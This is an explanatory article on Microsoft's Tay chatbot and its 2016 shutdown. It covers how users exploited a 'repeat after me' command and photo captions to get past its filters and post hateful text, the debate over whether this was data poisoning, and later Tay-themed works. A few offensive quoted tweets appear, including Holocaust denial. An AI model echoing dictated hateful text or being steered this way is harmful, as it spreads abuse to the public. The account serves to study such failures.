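# Microsoft Tay's last tweet: "c u soon humans need sleep now"

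## What Tay was and why Microsoft took it offline

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft took it offline about sixteen hours later, after it had posted a run of racist and sexist messages. Its last tweet before the shutdown, on 24 March, was "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". People still quote this casual goodnight because the timing makes it read like last words. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March, then soon took it offline again.

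Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing search team built Tay. They aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, because young adults were the main users of mobile chat services, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. Users could talk to it on Twitter, as @TayandYou, and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. (CIO also listed Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat; other launch reports did not.) Microsoft's web page for the bot, part of which a commenter copied to Product Hunt, gave the purpose as research on "conversational understanding". But Kati London, the researcher who led the development, told BuzzFeed News that Tay was "really designed to be entertainment".

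Tay entertained people mostly through its persona, a joking American girl of about nineteen who typed in slang and emoji. It could also do a few things on command, which TNW's *Microsoft just built a chatbot that talks like a teen, emoji included* (2016) lists as jokes, stories, games, horoscopes and comments on a user's photos. The character was openly a machine. In *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2016) reported that when a user asked Tay who had created it, it answered that a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab had, "what u would call my parents". The sign-off also combines machine and teenager, addressing its readers as "humans" and giving a teenager's excuse for leaving.

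Microsoft had already released a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China in 2014. People there turned to it after a broken heart or a lost job and often told it "I love you", according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Vanian put its audience at 15 million people on the social network Weibo. Two days later, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, gave a figure of about 40 million users. He explained that Tay was a first attempt to find out whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Xiaoice operated under tighter limits on speech, while Twitter already had a history of abuse and harassment.

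Microsoft disclosed what it used to build Tay but very little about how it combined the parts. It used public data that it had anonymised and filtered, machine learning, and text by an editorial staff that included improvisational comedians. In machine learning, a program extracts patterns from many examples and uses them to produce new text, so programmers don't have to write a rule for every case. Some of Tay's replies were canned, meaning that people had written them in advance and the system sent them automatically in set circumstances. According to New America, Tay had canned replies about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. The system also stored details that users volunteered, such as a nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code or relationship status, and CIO reported that Microsoft might retain anonymised conversations for up to a year.

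Microsoft did not say which public data it had used, what kind of model it had trained on them, or how much of Tay's output came from people. It declined to name the comedians. When BuzzFeed News asked how Tay got "smarter" with use, as the publicity promised, London replied, "That's part of the special sauce." Engineers outside Microsoft could only guess. One guess was a recurrent neural network, which builds a sentence word by word from the words before. Readers therefore cannot be sure from the output alone whether the model composed a given tweet, including the sign-off, or a comedian typed it weeks earlier.

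### How the failure unfolded

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed Tay's first afternoon on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He dated the earliest thread about Tay on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy baiting the public, to 11:00 on 23 March. For almost six hours, those users provoked the bot more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they had changed its behaviour. At about 16:50, a Twitter user found a command by accident, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions for it on 4chan, with an example.

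The command was "repeat after me". Davi Ottenheimer, whose work on the tweets had prompted Thomas to investigate, described the procedure in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). A user sent Tay the command, Tay replied that it would do its best, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted it. The user could then share a screenshot of only Tay's final post, as if Tay had written it unprompted.

*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, from BuzzFeed News, describes a user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay declined to comment on such issues, but the same user then got the remark by starting the repeat-after-me game. Microsoft insiders told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and the refusal suggests that something similar was working, though it evidently did not cover text that Tay merely copied. Users also exploited the photo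 feature, which circled a face in a picture and put a caption over it, by supplying a picture of Hitler.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) traced many of Tay's nastiest tweets to copying users' words, but also listed several offensive tweets that had another origin. The best known came in the middle of a dull conversation, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up and added a clapping-hands emoji. Within fifteen hours, Tay posted both hostile and enthusiastic tweets about feminism, an inconsistency that fits badly with the headlines about a chatbot converted to Nazism.

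It is uncertain what share of the tweets were dictated. Ottenheimer said that he had gone through tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was "almost always" the cause, but he published no count and described the examples he had posted as a small, non-random set. The Verge's claim that "many" were dictated is safer.

Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets by the time it signed off. That is about a hundred a minute over sixteen hours, too fast for any ordinary editorial staff to read each reply before it went out, and Microsoft deleted the worst ones afterwards. Accounts differ on whether the deletions came before the shutdown. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, says that Microsoft deleted tweets first and shut Tay down when that was not enough. The Verge reported that day that Tay signed off just past midnight and the clean-up began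 that morning. The Verge's account deserves more weight because it was written at the time, though it does not rule out a few earlier deletions. Business Insider, in a report now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, found Tay offline for "upgrades" with many of the bad tweets still up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016), most of the account's messages were gone by Thursday afternoon, and the sign-off was the latest one left.

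### The dispute over the cause

Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. On 24 March it told the press, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and said that these reflected the way some people were talking to Tay. Soon it was describing a "coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March, Lee published an apology on Microsoft's behalf and gave the explanation that the company has kept to since: "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee wrote that his team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies, stress-tested the bot and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He accepted full responsibility for the oversight and said that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

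He did not say what the vulnerability was. The repeat function is the obvious candidate, but he may also have meant the photo captions, since he apologised for "words and images". Thomas's timeline gives some support to the word "coordinated", because people shared instructions on a message board and acted on them, although the discovery itself was an accident.

Thomas thought that Lee had described the wrong kind of mistake. Lee's "oversight" implied too little testing against hostile users. On Exploring Possibility Space Thomas put the blame on ordinary quality assurance, the routine work of checking that software does what it should and nothing else before the public gets it. He argued that "repeat after me" could hardly be a product of the bot's conversational learning, since it was an order and not chat. It looked to him like a fixed rule, perhaps one that engineers had put in early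 on so that they could feed Tay a phrase and watch the result, and that nobody had removed. Tay plainly had other fixed rules; he pointed to one that dealt with Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the world of video games. (Replies of that sort also led some users to suspect that staff were rewriting Tay's opinions.)

He first wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come out again in later conversations. When he searched for examples and found none, he withdrew the claim and left the correction in place. As far as he could find, Tay had repeated the text once, on request, and the trolls had then spread it through retweets and screenshots.

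In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas then traced the rule to ALICE, an old open-source chatbot that runs on a long list of patterns and set responses in a language called AIML. One version of that list had an entry for "repeat after me", and he inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something similar and inherited the entry. The evidence is weaker than his title implies. In the list he found, the response to "repeat after me" is a refusal to play word games, and in the online version he tried, it is three dots. Only a different command, "repeat this", made ALICE echo the user. The find establishes that older chatbots had rules for such phrases, but it does not establish where Tay's rule came from. Thomas admitted that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong.

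There is also a fair case that the function was deliberate. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay was designed to repeat users' statements to engage them, much as the chatbot SmarterChild had done years before, and BuzzFeed News treated "repeat after me" as one of Tay's playful features, alongside photo captions. If so, Microsoft chose to let strangers dictate public messages to its account, and the fault was in the design rather than an oversight. Caroline Sinders, a specialist in conversational software, told the Los Angeles Times that Tay was "an example of bad design".

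Others hold that Tay did learn from its abusers. Security researchers classify the case as data poisoning, an attack in which people feed a learning system bad examples to change its later output. According to PromptRiskDB, users skewed Tay's data through the repeat function, and Tay then produced the same sort of language unprompted for innocent users. A 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, also in the AI Incident Database, makes the same argument, citing the Gervais tweet as its example.

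Thomas had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same tweet. He thought it was typical of software that joins words without understanding them: Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism from a large body of text and inserted Gervais's name into the sentence. Had the user asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Thomas suggested, the answer might have had the same form, with Jesus as the inventor of Christianity. If he was right, the words could have been in the system at launch. An incautious reply from before the public had access slightly supports his view. A BuzzFeed News reporter asked Tay whether it would kill baby Hitler, and it replied "Of course".

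Experts who commented at the time also disagreed. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told the Los Angeles Times that Tay had not learned racism and had probably just reflected what people told it. Sinders, in the same article, called it "a really good example of machine learning". Neither claimed any inside knowledge. Hammond also thought, wrongly, that Microsoft had made no effort to prepare Tay for sensitive topics. Tay had canned replies about Eric Garner.

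The public evidence shows that anyone could make Tay post anything by dictating it, and that many of the worst tweets came about this way, with no learning required. This favours Thomas and Ottenheimer's account over the popular story that Twitter corrupted the bot. The evidence doesn't show whether Tay repeated dictated text because of a leftover rule or a deliberate feature, and so whether the fault lay in testing or design. Nor does it explain the offensive tweets that nobody dictated. These may have come from what users had typed that afternoon or from public data that Microsoft had failed to clean, and the tweets would look the same either way. Finding out which would require knowing how Tay answered the same questions before the trolls arrived, or seeing the system's logs, and Microsoft released neither.

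## When the tweet was sent, who wrote it and whether it was the last

The full sign-off ends with a sparkling heart emoji that most quotations leave out. New America gives it as "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx💖". Without punctuation, the line can be read two ways. Most people take "humans" to be the readers Tay is addressing. But it could also be "c u soon", followed by "humans need sleep now", in which case people need sleep, not the bot.

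### The time of the tweet

News reports give three different times for the sign-off. The Seattle Globalist (2016), an outlet close to Microsoft's headquarters, put it at 9:20 p.m. on Wednesday 23 March. The trade publication eWEEK put it just after midnight on 24 March, and other reports put it at about 4 a.m. that Thursday. The tweet ID, the number at the end of the tweet's web address, shows that all three are correct and that the reporters used different time zones.

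Twitter designed its IDs to record time. It explained in *Announcing Snowflake* that it needed to issue tens of thousands of IDs a second from many machines without coordinating them, and wanted the IDs to sort roughly by date. Each ID is a 64-bit number that combines a timestamp, the number of the machine that issued it and a sequence number. X, as Twitter is now called, still documents this format and describes the timestamp as the moment the post was created.

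The machine number and the sequence number take up the last 22 binary digits of the ID, so dividing the ID by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder leaves only the timestamp. The timestamp is the number of milliseconds since Twitter's own starting point in November 2010. Epoch Converter's *Snowflake ID timestamps on Discord, X/Twitter, Instagram, Mastodon and others* gives that starting point as 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds after the start of 1970, when most computers start counting.

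Both MSPoweruser's *Microsoft pulls its AI chatbot after Twitter users taught it to be racist* (2016) and a Reuters story in The Express Tribune link to the sign-off, with the same ID, 712856578567839745. The calculation is:

712,856,578,567,839,745 ÷ 4,194,304 = 169,958,252,565 (dropping the remainder)

169,958,252,565 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,458,793,227,222 milliseconds

The tweet was sent at 04:20:27 UTC on 24 March 2016. It was 00:20 in New York and 21:20 on 23 March at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle. In London, where summer time had not yet begun, it was 04:20. The Seattle Globalist reported the time correctly to the minute.

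Twitter aimed to keep its IDs chronological to within about a second, so any error is too small to matter here. The method needs only a tweet's ID, so it also works on deleted tweets. *TweetedAt* (2019), by WS-DL, a university research group that studies web archives, describes using it to date tweets from a list of 107 deleted ones that nobody could match to an account.

The result also supports the usual claim that Tay was online for sixteen hours. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* dates the first tweet to 8:14 a.m. but does not give a time zone. If that is Eastern time, which the article uses for another event that day, the sign-off came 16 hours and 6 minutes later. If it is Pacific time, the gap was 13 hours and 6 minutes. New America's figure of 16 hours between the first message and the last suggests that the time is Eastern.

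Thomas dated the first 4chan thread about Tay to 11:00, but according to Know Your Meme, the news reached 4chan at around 2 p.m. Eastern. Thomas was probably using Pacific time, which is three hours behind. If he was, a user discovered "repeat after me" at 16:50 Pacific, and Microsoft left Tay online for another four and a half hours.

### Who wrote it

Nobody at Microsoft seems to have said publicly who wrote the sign-off. The company told reporters only that it had taken Tay offline and was making adjustments, and Lee did not mention the tweet in his apology.

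News outlets disagreed, at least in their wording, about who wrote the tweet. eWEEK wrote that "the company tweeted" it, and Know Your Meme said the Microsoft team posted it while shutting the bot down. The news agency AFP, in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), quoted the line without its last word and introduced it with "Tay said in its final post". None of them gave a source for the attribution. Reporters wrote "Tay said" about everything on the account, even text that users had dictated, and eWEEK may have meant only that the account belonged to Microsoft.

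A banner that Microsoft published at the top of Tay's website is better evidence. It read, "Phew. Busy day. Going offline for a while to absorb it all. Chat soon". This is very close to the sign-off, which also mentions a lot of talking, a break and a return soon. A chatbot would not normally be able to edit its own website, so a person presumably put the banner there.

People who sent Tay a private message after the shutdown got a different excuse. According to MSPoweruser, the reply was "Brb getting my upgrades fancy at the lab today so ttyl!" ("Brb" means "be right back" and "ttyl" means "talk to you later".) The Express Tribune reported that a Reuters reporter who messaged Tay on Thursday was also told it was away and would be back soon. Microsoft had already stopped Tay from chatting, so these replies were almost certainly canned. Someone at the company, whose editorial staff included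 comedians, had evidently written jokes about Tay's absence in Tay's voice.

The form of the sign-off also suggests that a person wrote it. Most of Tay's tweets were replies, which began with the user's name. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduces one, a compliment to @UchoaYI about a piece of art. The sign-off, as New America quotes it, has no name at the front and was addressed to everybody, like the account's opening "hellooooooo" to the world. It also came just before Microsoft took Tay offline. A program that built its replies from patterns in other people's conversations would have had no information about the coming shutdown unless somebody had supplied it.

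None of this proves that a member of staff typed the line that night. The writers may have prepared it before the launch for whenever Tay had to go offline, since nothing in it refers to the abuse. It probably wasn't scheduled as a bedtime message, because people tend to set timers for the hour or the half-hour and this tweet went out at twenty past. But an employee could have sent a canned message that someone had written weeks earlier.

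If the model produced the sign-off itself, it would have had to generate a general farewell at just the right moment by chance. Even then, someone else might have written the words. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, wrote that it was a search engine and "NOT AI". Such a system would choose its replies from stored text instead of composing them. Nobody has confirmed the comment. Thomas found it believable but replied that he did not know how Tay worked internally.

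A person therefore probably wrote the tweet, but this is unconfirmed. The evidence does not show whether the author was a comedian, an engineer or someone in public relations.

### The second run

AFP's phrase "final post" was accurate for six days, until Tay started tweeting again on 30 March. The Loop's *Microsoft’s troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016) quotes a passage in which Thomas put the restart shortly after midnight Pacific time. This is consistent with a user's tweet included in Meyer's *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016). The tweet's ID, 715076724766195712, corresponds to 00:22:31 in Redmond.

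Tay seemed to behave more sensibly at first, according to The Guardian's *Microsoft’s racist chatbot returns with drug-smoking Twitter meltdown* (2016). Then it tweeted that it was smoking "kush", slang for marijuana, in front of the police. It went on to call itself "the lamest piece of technology" and say that it was supposed to be smarter than its reader. According to Know Your Meme, these words were a caption on a photograph of the actor Jim Carrey sitting at a computer. Tay had captioned photos since its launch, so this was probably a joke about the picture, though SiliconANGLE interpreted it as an "early-life crisis".

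Tay then got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* suggests that this was probably a canned reply to anyone who messaged Tay too often, and that Tay had somehow sent it to itself. Tay would then have treated its own tweet as another message from an overactive user and kept replying to itself until somebody stopped it. Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* likewise describes the account tweeting at itself and instantly replying.

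The guess fits the wording, which is tidy, polite and more like a system notice than the persona's slang. It also explains why so many people saw the tweets. Twitter normally showed a reply only to people who followed both the sender and the recipient. When Tay replied to itself, it was both sender and recipient, so the reply could reach all its followers. Tay had more than 200,000 followers according to Meyer, and more than 210,000 according to The Guardian.

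Thomas noticed that all the tweets contained other users' names, and Meyer wrote that Tay was addressing several accounts besides its own. The Register's *Microsoft's bigoted teen bot flirts with illegali-Tay in brief comeback* (2016) assumed that users were bombarding Tay with messages. Real users could have set off the canned reply while Tay's own name got in among theirs. A ZDNet report, carried in MacSurfer's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy*, describes people who were flooded with tweets as a result of unfollowing Tay and had to block the account.

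Estimates of how much Tay posted vary widely. Business Insider estimated "likely hundreds" of tweets. A Reuters story published by Gadgets 360, *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*, also gives a figure in the hundreds, but for the number of profiles that received the message, judging by screenshots. Thomas reported more than 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, or between four and five a second, which agrees with Meyer's "several times per second".

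The account's tweet count also supports the higher figure. Tay had sent a little over 96,000 tweets by the sign-off, and ZDNet reported that the count stood at 100,000 after the second run before falling to 98,900 as tweets disappeared. The increase roughly matches Thomas's figure. This is only a rough check, because Microsoft had deleted tweets in the meantime and Thomas may have used the same counter.

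Microsoft ended the second run by making the account private, so that only existing followers could see its tweets. The company said Tay had been "inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period of time" during testing. Five days earlier, Lee had promised not to bring Tay back too soon.

Thomas suspected a hack. He wrote that the new tweets were unlike the earlier ones "in style, structure, or sentience", and that the sequence of events pointed to an intruder. Hill called Thomas's evidence "pretty compelling" in *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*. ZDNet took Microsoft's statement to mean that nobody had hacked the account, although the statement as quoted does not mention hacking.

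An accident during testing is the more likely explanation. Thousands of copies of one canned reply would look very different from Tay's usual conversation with or without an intruder. An intruder could also have posted almost anything to the account's 200,000 followers, so a message telling people to take a rest would be an odd choice.

According to Hill, the last tweet of the second run convinced Thomas. It was a picture of binary code that spelled "u suck" in ASCII, a standard system for representing letters as numbers. Thomas thought it looked like a hacker's joke. If he had the order right, this picture was Tay's last post on Twitter, six days after the sign-off.

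Thomas's account is the only evidence for it, since Hill was repeating what he had written. Microsoft soon hid the account, and thousands of its tweets disappeared, so there is little left to check. Heinz asked for Tay's tweets in *TayTweets Dataset?*, a thread on a mailing list for internet researchers, and a reply pointed to the Internet Archive, which has several snapshots of the account starting on 24 March. A full list of tweet IDs from 30 March would settle the order, because later tweets generally have higher numbers. Until somebody produces one, it is unconfirmed which tweet was Tay's last.

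## How a sign-off came to be quoted as last words

By 25 March 2016, the news agency AFP had called the sign-off Tay's "final post on Twitter", and Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, had called it the "last message before disappearing". Both meant that it was Tay's latest message so far, not that Tay was gone for good. In *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot*, AFP explained that Tay was offline for adjustments to its software, and the word "grounds" in the headline implied a temporary punishment, as when parents ground a teenager. Reuters wrote that Microsoft was making its changes "while the account is quiet".

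Other writers that week played along with the bedtime joke. The Verge wrote that "the bot called it a night", in a passage that also appears on Zeus News (2016). Edmonds (2016), in *Microsoft shuts down Tay on Twitter after it learns to be racist*, ended by replying to the tweet: "Until next time, Tay." On 30 March, the day of Tay's second run, The Federalist (2016) referred to "poor once-racist, now-napping Tay". The Mary Sue's *Microsoft’s Youth-Focused Chatbot Learned Racism From the Internet* came closest to an obituary, saying that Tay "left our world for the time being with one last tweet", though "for the time being" suggests the departure was temporary. Gadget Hacks' *It Only Took Twitter 16 Hours to Make This Chatbot Racist* quoted the "final tweet" and added that Tay "hasn't been back yet".

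Snopes and Know Your Meme both updated their pages to cover Tay's second run, so a reader who finishes either page can see that the sign-off wasn't Tay's last tweet. Snopes quotes the sign-off without calling it the last tweet. It first said it was "not clear what will happen to Tay", then added an update after the bot returned. Know Your Meme covers the events of 30 March in a separate section headed "Reactivation".

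The 2019 essay by New America leaves out Tay's second run, and the sign-off reads like last words there. The essay opens with Tay's first greeting and the sign-off, one above the other. It then describes "a day in the life" of an artificial intelligence, counts the hours between "its first message and its last", and refers to Tay's "short life". It also lists taking Tay "offline permanently" among Microsoft's responses to the bad publicity, just before the public apology. This places the permanent shutdown too early, since Lee still wrote in the apology about bringing Tay back.

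"c u soon humans need sleep now" works as Tay's last words only if a writer leaves out the second run, when Tay posted thousands of copies of "You are too fast, please take a rest." The omission is understandable, because a story that begins with "hello" and ends with "c u soon" is neater.

### The wording

Hardly anyone has copied the tweet exactly. AFP capitalised the opening as "C U soon". Reuters capitalised only the C and added a full stop. On the Snopes page, a question mark appears in place of the heart emoji, so the tweet seems to end with a question, "thx?" The globe emoji in Tay's first tweet also became a question mark there, giving "w?rld". New America kept the heart, which changes the tone slightly, because a message that ends with a heart is hard to read as very ominous.

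The short form, "c u soon humans need sleep now", is a bigger change because it leaves out "so many conversations today thx". This is only a reading of the text, but the missing words give a reason for being tired and thank the people responsible, as a guest might when leaving a party. Without them, only a promise to return and an unexplained need for sleep remain, and sleep is a very old euphemism for death.

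The short form also makes it easier to read "humans need sleep now" as a remark about humans instead of a goodbye to them. In the full tweet, "so many conversations today" explains the need for sleep, and it most naturally refers to Tay, which had been in all of the conversations, while each user had been in only a few. The banner on Tay's website, with its "Busy day", also presented Tay as the tired one. Without the phrase about conversations, the line can pass for a machine's comment that humans, unlike it, need sleep. That reading is eerier and makes for better last words, but it fits the full tweet less well.

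Later readers find "c u soon" ironic, but it wasn't ironic on the night. Whoever wrote the line may well have expected Tay back within days, and Tay did return briefly within a week. But Microsoft never properly relaunched it, and in December 2016 released a successor under another name, Zo. Readers who knew this could see a broken promise in the tweet, or a machine that did not know what was about to happen to it.

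### Works that give Tay an afterlife

Artists and writers have taken the idea of a dead Tay much further than the news reports did, mostly without using the sign-off. The main work is *im here to learn so :))))))*, a 2017 video installation by Zach Blas and Jemima Wyman. According to their statement, it "resurrects" Tay, which "was terminated after only a single day of existence", and the new Tay talks about "life after AI death".

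According to the Whitney Museum's *Visual description*, three flat screens hang in a row on a wall, surrounded by a fourth video projected across the whole wall. The videos play in sync on a loop of 27 minutes and 32 seconds. The museum, in New York, owns one of an edition of five and exhibited it in 2023.

Tay is on the middle screen for most of that time, as a floating 3D head. Blas and Wyman modelled it on the bot's Twitter profile picture, which was already distorted by digital glitches. The head has cracks, blurred patches and a bright stripe down one side, and the Whitney compares the face to "a forensic reconstruction of a shattered skull". The projection behind it comes from DeepDream, Google software that exaggerates the patterns it finds in an image. Google had trained it on pictures of animals, so eyes and puppies keep appearing in the pink and blue clouds.

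This Tay is chatty and rather pleased with itself. *Look closer at this notorious pro-Trump Twitter bot*, an early 2020 review in NOW Toronto, describes it boasting that it "specialized in awesome" during its short time on Twitter, and stopping to dance to Corona's "The Rhythm of the Night". It also complains about the exploitation of female chatbots and the trouble of having a body, then recounts a nightmare of being trapped inside a neural network, the kind of pattern-finding program that DeepDream runs on.

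The nightmare leads to the artists' main argument, which is about apophenia, the habit of seeing patterns in random information. Blas and Wyman argue that Silicon Valley's image-making software and the software that security agencies use against terrorism are both driven by this search for patterns. The image software can mistakenly put a puppy in a cloud, while Tay gives the example of a security algorithm that mistakes a wedding party in Pakistan for a meeting of terrorists. Tay's death helps the artists make this argument because a bot that its maker has already switched off can look back and criticise the industry that built it. In the installation, they say much less about how Microsoft ended the experiment.

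The installation quotes real tweets. Whenever the soundtrack reaches the word "tweeted", the two side screens show a screenshot of one of Tay's posts for five seconds, and nobody reads it aloud. The Whitney gives two examples, "not really sorry" and "please don't cry". Neither the museum, the artists in their statement, nor NOW Toronto mentions the sign-off. It could still be among the screenshots the museum doesn't list, but there is no evidence that it is.

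NOW Toronto also mistakenly says that the installation's title comes from Tay's "inaugural tweet". Kotaku's *Microsoft Releases AI Twitter Bot That Immediately Learns How To Be Racist*, written the day after the launch, gives the first tweet as "Hellooooooo world!!!", and Snopes and New America have the same greeting with a globe for the "o". The title probably comes from a different tweet, since it has the persona's spelling and use of smileys, and the artists based the dialogue on Tay's tweets. Their statement gives no source for the title.

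The installation has travelled widely, and descriptions of it have repeated the story that Tay lasted one day. ZKM, a media-art museum in Karlsruhe, showed the work from September 2018 to June 2019, and its page *im here to learn so :))))))* repeats the artists' sentence about Tay's termination word for word. The Whitney's text also describes Tay as "terminated after a day". Neither description mentions the second run. The 2018 Guangzhou Triennial in China dropped the installation along with several other works on AI and biotechnology. NOW Toronto's reviewer guessed that officials disliked the link the installation draws between chatbots and surveillance.

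Critics have mostly written about death and revival. The curator Filippo Lorenzin, quoted in NOW Toronto, called it a work "about digital afterlife". Blas's bibliography lists an essay by Elmira Sharipova in *Moscow Art Magazine* with "Frankenstein's stitches" in its title, a comparison that fits the patched-together face. It also lists a long article by Seo Ji Soo in the *Journal of AI Humanities* that reinterprets the Tay incident through the installation. Alison Cooley, who curated the Toronto-area exhibition, focused more on the company, telling NOW Toronto that the quick shutdown showed how technology firms avoid responsibility for their platforms instead of finding ways to make them fairer.

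Ernest Davis's comic poem *The Tragic Tale of Tay the Chatbot* tells the story as a fall from innocence. Trolls and goblins meet online to decide how to destroy Tay. An ogre called Gauthrok wants to wreck Microsoft's servers, and Rosa Dartle, who has the name and scar of a character in *David Copperfield*, wants to take over the Twitter account and spread malware. They choose the plan of Zack, the dullest-looking of them, who proposes teaching Tay hate speech because he thinks corrupting something pure is more fun than breaking it. Davis adopts the popular account in which Tay learned its views from its abusers, though he mentions that somebody had hardwired it to sidestep controversial topics.

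Davis has Microsoft's researchers weep as they switch Tay off, and writes that nothing has been heard from it since. He then corrects himself in brackets, saying that once, "by a strange mistake", Tay "briefly was allowed to wake", and that its words were "An echo from beyond the grave". Within four lines, Tay goes from being asleep to being dead. The sign-off has been reinterpreted in the same way, although Davis does not quote it. Unlike New America, he includes Tay's second run, and he reconciles it with Tay's death by presenting it as a haunting. His moral is that engineers should not release a program that combines learning, autonomy and internet access, as Tay did, until they can guarantee that it is safe.

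Tay's admirers on the far right revived it more crudely. According to Know Your Meme, a cartoon version of Tay by users of 4chan's /pol/ board grew more popular after the first shutdown. It wore Nazi clothing and had the Microsoft logo on its ponytail. In January 2024 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched 91 chatbot characters, including one called Tay that used the original's profile picture.

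Gilbert reported in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that Gab described its Tay chatbot as "sassy and offensive" and that the name was probably a reference to Microsoft's bot. When asked about the Holocaust, Gab's Tay called it a hoax. Microsoft's Tay had also denied the Holocaust, but Microsoft was embarrassed and apologised. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, told WIRED that his platform was "unbiased and uncensored" and that he had built something people wanted. Gab's default chatbot, Arya, had a written instruction to believe that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated. Gab took the name, face and reputation of Microsoft's Tay, but nothing suggests that it had any of Microsoft's software.

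### Retellings since 2025

Tay returned to the news in 2025 because of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In May of that year Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and in July it praised Hitler. Journalists cited Tay as a precedent. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) described how Twitter users had baited Tay. The Intercept (2025) quoted two of Tay's tweets, one praising Hitler and one denying the Holocaust, which were far more relevant to the comparison with Grok than its sign-off was.

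The fullest of these retellings is Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?*, whose headline describes "an AI so evil it had to be erased (twice)". Rael Hornby tells the story from the launch to the second run and never quotes the sign-off. In his version, Microsoft shuts Tay down, Tay returns like a horror-film villain that "refused to stay down", and Microsoft shuts it down again. The sign-off would not work as last words in this version because Tay comes back. "Erased" also goes further than the facts in the article, since Hornby notes that the TayTweets account is still on X, locked and dormant.

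## The claim that Tay was killed

When people say that Tay was killed, they may mean that Microsoft silenced a thinking being, that Microsoft damaged Tay's mind before the shutdown, or that internet trolls destroyed the bot. Often they mean only that Microsoft switched it off. The evidence for each claim is different, and only the last is close to what happened.

### The petition to free Tay

On 24 March 2016, the day of the first shutdown, somebody opened a Change.org petition to Microsoft titled *Freedom for Tay* (2016). It had 10,623 supporters when it closed. Other users posted under the hashtag #FreeTay, though it isn't clear what they wanted. In 2018 a reader asked on Wikipedia's *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* (2016), where editors discuss the article on Tay, whether the hashtag meant that people wanted the bot reactivated, but nobody replied.

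The petition's author first argued that a true AI would learn right from wrong by itself, so Microsoft should not censor Tay's thoughts, especially while its mind was still developing. In the author's view, removing things that Tay could think, say or do would stop it from reasoning, make it less useful for research and deny it a freedom of expression that humans have. The main charge was that if "Tay is sentient", Microsoft's treatment of it amounts to slavery, and people who believe in equality must treat Tay as an equal. The author objected to Tay's captivity and assumed that Microsoft could still set it free, but did not say that Tay was dead.

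The charge of slavery depends entirely on whether Tay was sentient, meaning able to feel. The author's only evidence was that Tay had learned from people. Plenty of software learns from people without anyone thinking it sentient. A spam filter, for instance, learns from the messages its user marks as junk.

What little outsiders know about Tay's design does not support the argument. According to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), Tay was based on the technology behind Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. That technology stored common conversational scenarios, searched them and ranked the possible answers. Xiaoice's developers claimed their scenarios covered 51 per cent of common human conversations. This design gives some support to the anonymous commenter who said Tay was really a search engine.

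Microsoft had also deliberately made both bots unpredictable and irrational so that they would seem less like machines. A rude or capricious reply from Tay could easily look like a sign that it had a will of its own, even though the designers wanted it to reply that way. In an interview carried by the radio station WRVO (2016), a presenter said that Tay had "developed a mind of her own - sort of".

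People had made the same mistake about much simpler programs. Neff and Nagy describe ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It identified the keywords in a message and their context, then chose a rule for rephrasing the message as a reply. Users told it their secrets, and many still took it seriously after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. A user's feeling of talking to somebody is therefore poor evidence that a program has a mind.

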